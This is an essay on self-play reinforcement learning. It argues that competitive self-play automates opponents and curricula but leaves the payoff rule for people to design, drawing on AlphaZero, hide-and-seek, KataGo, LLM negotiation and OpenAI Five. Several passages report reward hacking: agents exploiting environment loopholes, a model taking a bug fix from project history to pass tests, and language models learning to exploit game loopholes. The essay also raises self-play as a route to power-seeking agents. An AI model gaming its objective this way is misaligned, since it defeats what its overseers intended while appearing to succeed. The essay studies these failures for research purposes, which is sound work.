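# Self-play and the choice of objective: what a competitive game still leaves people to specify

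## What self-play automates and what the designer still supplies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a score for how well things went, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the agent's opponents or partners are current or past copies of itself. The best-known systems trained this way play board games. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly by playing itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, four games to one. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had expected a program that strong to be at least ten years away.

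An agent that practises against itself always has an opponent of about its own level, and nobody has to design that opponent or plan a curriculum. Self-play therefore removes some of the human work in training. Whether it also removes the work of deciding what counts as doing well is a separate question.

### The parts of a game

The standard description of a world with several learners in it is the stochastic game. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines one by these parts, along with a rule for where play starts:

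- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states S, the situations the world can be in (in Go, the position on the board and whose turn it is);
- a set of actions A_i for each player i;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ when the players together take the actions a = (a_1, …, a_n) in state s;
- a payoff rule R_i(s, a, s′) for each player, which turns what just happened into a number.

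Each player tries to maximize its own long-run payoffs. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) points out that a game with only one player is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem, and that a game with only one state is a table of payoffs, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The states, actions and transition rule make up the environment, the world in which the agent acts, though usage of the term varies. Barber and Denain, in an early 2026 survey for the research group Epoch AI on the business of building training environments, note that traditional terminology counts the reward function as part of the environment. So "we automated the environment" could mean that a machine built the world, or that it also decided what to reward. The argument about self-play depends on distinguishing these two meanings.

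In ordinary reinforcement learning, people supply both the environment and the payoff rule. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. The developer pays a data vendor for a clone of PowerPoint, which is the environment in which the model practises. Because a "good" slide deck is hard to define, the vendor may also hire management consultants and professional designers to write a grading rubric, which serves as the payoff rule.

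Self-play changes the arrangement in one place. The agent plays a copy of itself, the payoff rule scores the result, training adjusts the agent, and the improved agent (or a selection of its earlier versions) becomes the next opponent. Murphy's formalism shows what has moved. Write π_j for player j's policy, its rule for choosing actions in each state. If the players choose independently, then from player i's seat the world follows

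T_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i) · Π π_j(a_j | s),

where a_−i stands for the other players' actions, the sum runs over all of these and the product over all players j other than i. In words: to know what will follow my move, average over what the others might do. As the others learn, their policies change, and so T_i changes, even though the underlying T stays exactly as it was. Player i faces a new problem every time its opponents improve.

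Player i's reward function, R_i, does not depend on any opponent's policy, π_j. Player i's average reward changes as its opponents get better or worse, but the function that assigns rewards to events is still the one the designer wrote before the first game.

| Part | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| States, actions, transition rule | People build them | People build them, or borrow an existing game |
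| Opponents and partners | Usually none, or ones that people program | Copies of the agent |
| Order and difficulty of challenges | People choose and grade the tasks | Follows from the copies' own progress |
| Payoff rule | People write a test, grader or rubric | People write it, often as "who won?" |

The technical literature also treats the reward function as something the designer supplies. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a reward function for each agent in its definition of a game, and allows cooperating agents to share one. Newer work applies self-play to language models, commonly with a proposer that sets problems and a solver that answers them. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba et al., 2025), a single model takes both roles, so it needs no human-written questions. The algorithm's required inputs still include a reward function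 that scores an answer to a question.

### The problem problem

One reason to automate the creation of training environments is what Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call the "problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. An agent can become only as clever as its environments require, so making cleverer agents takes more environments, and more varied and complex ones. Building them by hand is slow, much like designing video games, and they doubted that it could scale indefinitely.

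Their illustration is a solitary version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to run stones along the edge of the grid. Once a learner has found that, it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one and gets in the way of the black territory, produces Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The second player turns a single problem into a practically endless supply of them, even though the board is the same size and the stones work the same way.

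Leibo and colleagues use the example to show what a second player adds, but it also shows that the aim stays the same. The opponent makes it hard to surround territory, which was already the aim of the solitary game. Go also compares the two sides' totals, which the solitary game did not, and somebody had to specify that too.

Solving the problem problem has since become an industry. Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs, found that a single training task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack costs perhaps $300,000. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. *AutoGym* (2026) says that the bottleneck is the environment, or "gym", more than the learning algorithm, and that environments don't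 change once built.

Much of the expense goes on getting the difficulty right. Common training methods compare better attempts at a task with worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, while a task that the model solves about 70% of the time may be too easy to keep. Self-play calibrates difficulty with almost no extra work. In a symmetric game without draws, an agent playing an exact copy of itself wins half the time, however strong it becomes.

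Self-play isn't the only way to reduce the designer's labour. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,465 environments across 223 applications from reusable pieces, and one round of automatic repair raised the share that an agent could solve from 71.6% to 88.3%. *EnvHarness* (2026) describes a system that reshapes existing environments around an agent's weaknesses as it improves, which is close to what an opponent does in self-play. Each reshaped environment keeps its original verifier, the check that decides whether the agent succeeded, so the standard for success stays fixed while the challenges change, as in self-play.

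### Kinds of game, and how a payoff can go wrong

Opponents in self-play provide what Leibo and colleagues call an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises because learning agents keep changing the task for one another. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, hiders who learn to build walls give the seekers a reason to learn to use ramps. But the sequence can repeat without leading to improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock with paper gives the opponent a reason to switch to scissors, which gives the player a reason to go back to rock. For this reason, successful self-play systems usually train against a wide range of older copies of themselves as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues answered "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula would generate enough variety to solve the problem problem.

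Rock-paper-scissors is also the textbook example of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. If the winner gets +1, the loser gets −1. Chess and Go are also zero-sum when scored by who wins, and self-play has its strongest theoretical guarantee in two-player games of this type. Most dealings between people are not zero-sum. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The usual example is herders who share a pasture. Each gains by grazing more animals, but all of them lose if the grass runs out.

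In any type of game, a payoff rule can reward something its designer did not intend. Scoring well on the stated payoff in such a way is called specification gaming. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a model that has to fix a bug in a software project and may instead find the fix in the project's later history. The tests then pass, and the model is rewarded. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports a more deliberate test, using four games that each contained a loophole. Language models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

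Self-play removes only some of the tricks an agent learns. Its opponent, a copy of itself, will learn to punish a trick that loses games, but if the payoff rule counts a trick as winning, the copy will learn it too.

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case against treating self-play as an end to specification is short.

1. In self-play, copies of the agent supply a run of challenges at a suitable difficulty.
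2. Training also needs a standard of success, a payoff rule that determines which behaviour to reinforce.
3. The copies do not supply that standard. They play under it.
4. So someone must still choose it, and choose it so that maximising it produces the behaviour they want.

Step 4 describes objective design. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) comes closest to making this argument in print. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines an agent learning inside a closed system, which takes in nothing from outside, while an outside observer judges how well the agent is doing. Self-play is a leading example. The observer's judgement cannot reach the agent, so the agent must learn from a stand-in that somebody built into the system beforehand, such as a reward function or an automatic critic. The stand-in has to match what the observer wants and keep matching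 it as the agent gets stronger. Schaul says this places "a significant burden on the system at set-up time". Reinforcement learning is good at correcting an agent's behaviour in response to feedback, but it has no way to correct the feedback itself.

Schaul thinks that, given well-matched feedback and broad enough experience, such a system could improve until it ran out of computing resources. In his mathematical example, the observer cares about one famous conjecture, and the agent earns a point each time a proof-checking program accepts a new proof of any statement on a list. This reward differs from the observer's real aim but is very hard to cheat. Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most self-play work with language models has likewise stayed in code and mathematics, where automatic verifiers supply the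 reward. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) calls a reliable reward signal a central obstacle for methods that pair a proposer with a solver.

Step 3 is hard to deny because it follows from how a game is constructed. But the argument establishes only that someone must choose a payoff rule, which for Go took a line of code. To show that self-play moves the work of specification instead of ending it, one must also show that this choice is hard for the behaviour people actually want, and perhaps nearly as hard as designing the tasks would have been. The four steps don't establish this, and most of the disagreement is about it.

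The question matters for AI risk because people disagree about how hard it would be to train a model that strongly seeks power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Developers have few environments that reward an agent for seeking power in general, and some people see this as an obstacle to training such a model. Others reply that self-play could get around this obstacle, because power is useful against rivals who keep improving. Steven Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* asks instead which reward functions, if any, would produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power.

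There are three competing views of how much work the designer has left. The first is that a win-or-lose rule is enough, because it takes almost no effort to write and competition produces the rest. The second is that even a simple-looking payoff encodes the designer's intent, as do the rules around it. The third is that a system can generate the objective as well as the opponents and the tasks. People who hold these views disagree about what self-play converges to outside two-player zero-sum games, what game could reward open-ended gains in power, and whether the strategies that win in training carry over to other settings as the designer intended.

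## The view that a win-or-lose rule is enough

People who hold this view accept that somebody has to choose the payoff, but they think the choice is tiny. A person writes a short rule, such as "checkmate wins", and competition between copies of a program produces strategies that nobody described, including some that nobody could have.

### AlphaZero

Chess allows a comparison between a program that people specified in detail and one that they did not. Stockfish, which won the 2016 championship for chess engines, was built on people's opinions about what tends to win. It judged a position by adding up features that its developers had written by hand, such as the value of each piece, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The developers also gave it a book of opening moves and a table of solved endgames.

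DeepMind's AlphaZero had none of them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of the game and started it from random play. Its training repeats four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position s and returns two things: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the final result.
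2. Before each move, the program searches ahead through 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. The share of visits each move receives gives a better set of probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from these. It chooses the moves for both sides in this way.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
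4. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

and the adjusted network plays the next games.

The first term of the loss pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's initial move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. All of AlphaZero's knowledge of good play traces back to how games end, because the network learns its forecasts from results, the search relies on those forecasts, and the network learns its move probabilities from the search.

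AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined only about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. With nearly the same settings it also learned shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 to 40. During its chess training it found and regularly played each of the 12 openings most common among human players, without having seen a human game.

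Besides saving labour, self-play gave programs knowledge that people had been unable to write down. Plaat notes that no scientist had managed to write good rules of thumb for judging a Go position, so a program had to learn this from records of games or from self-play. With self-play, people could specify what counted as a win without having to explain how to achieve one.

Besides the result, people gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator of each game. They counted chess and shogi games that ran too long as draws, and scored over-long Go games under a formal version of the rules. They also decided what a draw was worth. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, maximised its probability of winning, which is enough for a game without draws. Chess has draws, and AlphaZero scored them as 0, exactly halfway between a win and a loss. A player who needs a win to take a tournament would value a draw differently.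 These are small decisions, though, and the view is correct for board games, because the payoff rewards winning and that is what the program's designer wants.

### "Something out of nothing"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its research, had made the general case six months before AlphaZero appeared. In an email of 12 June 2017 to Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces, he described self-play as a key path to artificial general intelligence. He argued that well-matched agents would keep challenging one another, as children do, even if they were superintelligences. Each agent could meet the challenge only by outsmarting the others, so all would be under constant pressure to become more intelligent. Self-play yields "something out of nothing", he wrote, because a game with simple rules can have an immensely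 complex best strategy.

Sutskever later added an economic argument. Training data is harder to get than computing power, and self-play turns computing power into training data. AlphaZero is a good example, since it used thousands of specialised chips to generate 44 million games of chess in nine hours. In the abstract of his talk *Meta Learning and Self Play*, Sutskever also credited self-play with "a potentially indefinite incentive for improvement".

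Bansal, Pachocki, Sutskever and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, using two kinds of simulated body, one shaped like a human and one like a four-legged ant. The bodies met in four contests: a race past each other to opposite goals, a version in which one side only had to block, sumo wrestling, and a penalty shoot-out. The winner generally received +1000 and the loser −1000. The agents learned to tackle, to duck under a blocker's raised arms, and to feint so that a goalkeeper went the wrong way. One sumo wrestler learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. The payoff contained no term for any of these moves, and the researchers concluded that competition can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment in which it takes place.

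They could not start from the win-or-lose rule alone, though. A random chess game sometimes ends in checkmate, but a humanoid that cannot yet walk will almost never kick a ball past a defender by accident, and without an occasional win there is nothing to reinforce. So they added a second payoff for basic movement and phased it out. At step t of a contest that ends at step T, the agent received

r_t = α_t · s_t + (1 − α_t) · [t = T] · R.

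Here s_t is the movement payoff, R is the payoff for winning or losing, and the bracket equals 1 at the last step and 0 before it. The weight α_t falls to zero over the first 10–15% of a typical training run. In humanoid sumo, s_t rewarded staying upright and close to the centre of the ring, with deductions for effort and hard impacts. Bansal and colleagues found this early movement payoff crucial.

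Agents that kept the movement payoff throughout training lost clearly to agents that had moved on to pure competition, which supports the view that a win-or-lose rule is enough. The sumo wrestlers that kept the payoff only stood up and moved to the centre, and the goalkeeper learned to stay on its feet but not to defend. Each had learned what the hand-written payoff rewarded. Once agents could move well enough to learn from the win-or-lose rule, they did better with that rule alone.

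Two other details fit this view less well. In the sumo and the race, both sides received a penalty of 1000 for a draw, the same as for a defeat. This presumably discouraged stand-offs, but it also meant that the contests were not zero-sum, since both players could lose at once. In the shoot-out, the designers wanted slightly more than for the goalkeeper to keep the ball out. They gave a successful goalkeeper 500 extra for touching the ball and another 500 for finishing upright, because these bonuses produced defending that looked more realistic.

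Sutskever, the view's best-known advocate, claimed less for self-play than his email might suggest. He treated it as a way to make agents capable, not as a way to decide what they should do. *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018) records him saying that complexity in self-play has basically no bound "if you set it up just right". He then discussed alignment separately and described a different technique, in which people compared pairs of behaviours and training fitted a reward function to their judgements. He expected researchers to solve the technical problem of conveying goals to AI systems, but added, "It is the choice of the goals that will be hard."

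### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the best example for this view outside board games, because its agents had far more freedom than a chess player. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes games between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with realistic physics. The arena held three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms that a program laid out anew for each game. An agent could move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

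A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, each hider received +1 while all the hiders were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite.

The agents went through six stages of strategy. Baker and colleagues give the episode counts for stages two to five, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the count for stage six.

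| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From early in training |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
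| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

Each stage is a response to the one before it, so the sequence is what Leibo and colleagues call an autocurriculum. The researchers had expected it to end at the fourth stage, since the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. But about 270 million games later, the seekers found box surfing. The simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could stand on a box, grip it, and move with the box underneath. OpenAI says its researchers hadn't known the environment allowed some of these strategies.

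The hiders also learned to divide the work, often fetching separate boxes for the same fort. When they had to lock boxes against surfers, teams of two locked 25% more than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The payoff contained no term for boxes, ramps, locking or cooperation.

To test whether competition was responsible for the agents' behavior, Baker and colleagues compared it with count-based exploration, which also trains an agent without setting it a task. The agent counts its visits N(S) to each state S and receives a reward of 0.1/√N(S) on each visit. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01, so the agent does best by seeking out states it has rarely visited.

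The result depended on how the researchers defined a state. When they included only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved around a great deal and pushed the boxes. It moved the boxes much less when they added rotation and speed, and less still when they included everything a hide-and-seek agent can observe. This may be because almost every moment is new when described in that much detail, so the agent can collect the reward without touching anything. A more sophisticated method designed for detailed observations did only slightly better.

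Baker and colleagues concluded that count-based exploration requires people to choose by hand which features of the world are interesting, and that self-play does not. Their hide-and-seek agents received the full set of observations and still built shelters. This is a real advantage because it leaves people less to specify. But the researchers had already picked out some interesting features when they built the world, by including boxes that block sight, ramps that reach the top of a box, and a command for locking objects in place. The agents worked out how to use these by competing.

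### Penalties, walls and ramps

The payoff also included a penalty beyond "+1 if hidden, −1 if seen". An agent that strayed too far outside the arena, a square 18 metres across, received −10. Packt's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents* repeats OpenAI's explanation that, without this penalty, hiders in rare cases learned to pick up a box and run away with it endlessly. Those hiders were playing well under the original rule because no seeker could see them. This was specification gaming, and a person had to add the penalty to rule it out.

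Other tricks exploited the physics. Hiders learned to force ramps out of the arena, and seekers learned to run a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. In a simpler version of the game, with a single fixed room, the designers penalised agents for taking objects outside as well as for leaving.

The preparation phase takes up only one line in the rules, but it gave hiders 40% of the game to build in safety. As they learned to make forts, they moved and locked many more boxes during that time. If seekers could have moved and scored from the first step, a hider that stopped to build would presumably have been in view while it worked. The length of the phase also helped to determine which strategies could succeed. Surf defence did not stop the hiders' average payoff from falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before they had locked every box.

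The environment mattered even more. Baker and colleagues reran the experiment with less and less variety in the arena but the same amount of data in each training update. They counted how many stages appeared each time.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
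| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

The agents still reached all six stages with one player on each side and a fixed set of boxes, as long as there were random walls. Without walls they reached four stages, and without walls or varied teams they reached only two. In some of the two-stage runs, the hiders never built a fort and instead ran away, using boxes as moving shields. The hide-and-seek rule was the same in every run, so it cannot explain the six stages by itself.

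This is in tension with the claim that behaviour can become far more complex than the environment. Bansal and colleagues stressed how simple a competitive environment could be. Baker and colleagues were more cautious, suggesting that simple rules might lead to open-ended growth "in sufficiently complex environments". They also thought that their own game would probably never go beyond six stages, because the arena allows only so many strategies. Even an endless supply of well-matched opponents does not help once agents have found every strategy the environment allows. Sutskever's "without bound" is therefore true of the incentive to improve, but not necessarily of the improvement itself.

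Other designers have had less success. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) built a competitive world with realistic physics and reported "some simple emergent strategies". This was a master's project, so it is weak evidence about what a large laboratory could achieve, but it suggests that competition does not automatically produce a long sequence of inventions.

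### How small the patches were

A defender of the view can answer that these are minor repairs. The complete payoff for hide-and-seek, including the penalty and the preparation phase, still fits in two sentences, and with it the agents learned to build forts, use ramps, surf and divide labour. A program placed the walls at random, which takes much less work than designing levels. Bansal and colleagues took their movement payoffs from earlier work and did not tune the weights. Getting this much behaviour by writing a separate reward for each skill would require far more specification.

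The reply is right about how much people had to write, but it underestimates what they had to know. Adding a −10 penalty for leaving the arena takes a moment, but someone first has to see a hider run off with a box or think of the possibility in advance. The score doesn't reveal the problem, because a hider that escapes this way looks like one that hides extremely well. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, when both teams are learning, a team's reward can't show whether the agents are improving or have stalled, and that watching the games to find out will become intractable as environments grow. A patch to a short rule is easy to write, but the need for it may be hard to discover, and becomes harder to discover with the complexity that makes self-play attractive.

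Baker and colleagues found that seemingly incidental choices about walls and objects, such as the minimum number of long boxes or whether locks belonged to a team or to an individual agent, could drastically increase the amount of training needed. The designer of a new game does not know in advance which of these choices will matter.

The reply also depends on the designer accepting whatever strategies win. When Baker and colleagues wanted hiders to build forts in a chosen spot, they changed the payoff. They put food in the middle of the arena and gave the hiders an extra +1 per step for each pellet they ate while hidden, and the hiders built around the food. In a second version, each pellet vanished when a hider reached it and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the sides of that square were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders eventually learned to build a fort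 large enough to enclose it. Under the same payoff, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves when the sides were a quarter as long. In a further variant, in which hiders had to guard food, they trapped the seekers in a corner instead of building the large fort that the researchers had hoped for.

This difficulty hardly arises in chess, where a surprising move that wins is a good move. In hide-and-seek, OpenAI's researchers wanted agents that used tools in ways people would recognise, and winning was a means of getting them. Box surfing shows how far winning can diverge from that aim. Baker and colleagues present it as the fifth stage of their agents' progress, but later in the same paper list it among the exploits of "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that future work should prevent. The seekers' score was the same under either description, so the researchers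 had to decide whether box surfing was what they wanted.

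## The view that the payoff still carries the designer's intent

On this view, the short rule that sets the payoff at the end of a game matters more than its length suggests. If a designer changes only the payoff and keeps the world and opponents the same, training will usually produce a different player. By choosing the payoff, the designer therefore chooses among the players that training could produce, intentionally or not. Self-play makes this choice matter more, because the opponents learn under the same payoff and push the agent to get better at whatever it rewards.

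Doubling every payoff, or adding 3 to all of them, does not change the ranking of strategies. In many positions, one move is also best by any sensible measure. The choice of payoff matters when a player has to trade one advantage against another, such as the safety of a win against its size in Go.

### A safe move and a greedy one

Suppose a Go player is choosing between two moves late in a game. The safe move wins by half a point with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses by half a point. The greedy move wins by 20 points with probability 0.90 and otherwise loses by 10. The numbers are invented, but Go players are familiar with this kind of choice.

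| Payoff | Safe move | Greedy move |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| The margin in points | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.49 | 0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 10 = 17 |

With the same board, rules and opponent, an agent that maximises the win-or-lose payoff should play safe, while one that maximises the margin should be greedy. Both payoffs are zero-sum, since one side's gain is the other's loss, so self-play can train either agent.

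The designer cannot learn from competition which agent is better. In this position the safe player would win more often, but that makes it better only for someone who already cares about winning often. Someone who bets on the margin would want the other player.

A designer could also mix the two, awarding 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a small amount w for each point of margin. The safe move is then worth 0.98 + 0.49w and the greedy move 0.80 + 17w. The greedy move is better once w exceeds 0.18/16.51, or about 0.011, so a bonus per point of only about 1% of the reward for a win is enough to reverse the decision.

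### Winning by half a point

AlphaGo's payoff depended only on whether it won or lost. On 23 May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explained afterwards that AlphaGo tries to maximise its probability of winning, whatever the size of the win, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017).

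A single narrow result is weak evidence, because an evenly matched game could also end narrowly. But Ke Jie resigned the other two games of the match, and Hassabis's explanation follows from the payoff. When several moves are nearly certain to win, a program with a win-or-lose payoff has no reason to choose the one with the largest margin.

That was harmless in a match, but David Wu had other uses in mind for KataGo, a Go program that also learned by self-play from random moves. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains, he wanted people to be able to analyse their own games with it and to play it at a handicap, with the weaker side getting extra moves at the start. In such games one side may be far ahead for a long time, and a program that cares only about the result has little basis for telling good moves from bad ones. So Wu added the score to the payoff. If x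 is the final margin, KataGo's search maximises the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the margin that the neural network predicts when the search begins, and c sets how much the score matters. The arctan curve is steep near x₀ and flattens further away, so KataGo benefits from taking likely points close to the predicted score but gains little from trying for a huge, improbable margin.

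Wu set c to 0.5 at the start of a 19-day training run and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The safe and greedy moves show what such an adjustment can do. With x₀ = 0 on a full-size board, 19 lines wide, they are worth:

| c | Safe move | Greedy move | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (winning only) | 0.980 | 0.800 | Safe |
| 0.4 | 0.987 | 0.974 | Safe |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 1.017 | Greedy |

The choice flips at about c = 0.43, between Wu's two settings. The centring also matters, because if the network expected to win by 17 points, the greedy move would come out ahead even at c = 0.4, by 0.812 to 0.798. Few real positions are this finely balanced, so an adjustment of this size would leave most moves unchanged. But the right value of c depends on what people will use the program for, and nothing in the rules of Go or in the play of KataGo's copies determines it.

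Wu's purpose also shaped the games KataGo practised on. He varied the board size and the second player's compensation points, and he made 5% of the games handicap games. He thought these settings probably had little effect on the program's strength. He chose them mainly to give it experience of the lopsided and mistake-filled positions that amateurs bring to it.

### One negotiation, three payoffs

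*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) reports an experiment that comes close to changing only the payoff. It used the game Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items and can score at most 10. The players exchange messages, then each secretly submits a proposal listing the items they will take. If the two proposals together add up to the full set, each player scores the value of their own share. Otherwise, both get zero.

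Write X for the first player's item score and Y for the second's. Liao and colleagues set the first player's payoff to

R₁ = X + λY,

and the second player's likewise, with X and Y swapped. With λ = 1 the players share one total and the game is fully cooperative. With λ = 0 each counts only its own items, which makes a mixed-motive game, since both still need a deal. With λ = −1 each player's payoff is its lead over the other, and the game is zero-sum.

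To train the model, the researchers had two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, play 500 games. They kept the dialogues that scored above the average, trained the model further on those, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. They also collected 1,175 games in which workers recruited online played against the cooperative and mixed-motive models.

| Payoff | Average score in self-play, before and after | Average score with people, before and at best |
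|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Mixed-motive (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Strictly competitive (λ = −1) | Always 0 | No full trial |

The cooperative scores are higher partly because they add two players' items together. The highest possible average in self-play was 15 for the cooperative game and 7.5 for the mixed-motive one. GPT-4, a stronger model that the researchers did not train, averaged 8.8 and 4.3.

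The payoff changed how the models talked. Under the cooperative payoff, their conversations grew longer, and they often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them. Under the mixed-motive payoff, their conversations grew shorter, and they used fewer different words. Liao and colleagues suggest that models that argued for too long tended not to reach a deal, so the filter removed their dialogues from the training data.

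However, much of what the models learned was the same under both payoffs. Before training, 6.8% of games ended in a valid agreement. Afterwards, 91.0% of cooperative games and 96.4% of mixed-motive games did, and this increase accounts for most of the rise in scores. The models had learned to follow the instructions and to stop inventing items. The share of messages with a false value, an impossible proposal or a contradiction fell from 24% to 4% in cooperative games and from 27% to 6% in mixed-motive games.

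The models showed little sign of having learned to bargain. When mixed-motive games with people ended in a deal, scores were almost uncorrelated with the amount of training (−0.04). The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the view. Changing the payoff changed the models' negotiating style, but the basic skill of completing a deal was worth learning under either payoff.

The strictly competitive version went worst. Whenever a deal puts one player ahead, the other would have done better with no deal and a score of zero. Few games produced a positive score, which left little to train on, so the researchers also kept zero-scoring games that had ended in a valid agreement. The models then agreed with their own copies more often, but through a strange convention in which each submitted the share that the other player was supposed to receive.

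Two copies of the model can each submit the other's share and still reach a deal, because the swapped proposals add up to the full set. With a partner who follows the instructions, the deal fails. If the model is supposed to get the books and its partner the hats, both claim the hats. In early trials with people, about 95% of games ended without agreement. The researchers then tested each round's model in 100 games against GPT-4 and found no improvement.

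Refusing a deal can be sensible under strict competition, so the low agreement rate is not clearly a failure. The swapped proposals are a clearer one, since the model had misunderstood what it was submitting. The payoff may not be the only cause, because the researchers had also changed the filter. GPT-3.5 was also a weak player at the start, and a stronger model might play enough good games to learn from.

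In Liao and colleagues' negotiation game, agents learned the least of use from self-play in the zero-sum version, the one closest in form to Go. Making a game zero-sum does not guarantee that agents trained on its payoff will learn the skill the designer has in mind. Liao and colleagues could take their reward from the game itself, but they expect real-world uses to need learned evaluators, which are models trained to judge how well an agent has done.

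### OpenAI Five's list of rewards

The negotiation experiment had one number to set, while OpenAI Five, the best-known self-play system for a team video game, had dozens. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy a building at the center of each other's base, with each player controlling one "hero". A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions for each hero. In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

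Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal as maximising the probability of winning. Their payoff rule, though, had 20 other entries besides the win. Some of them were:

| Event | Payoff | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
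| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining a unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who did it |
| Each second spent in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero in the wrong lane |

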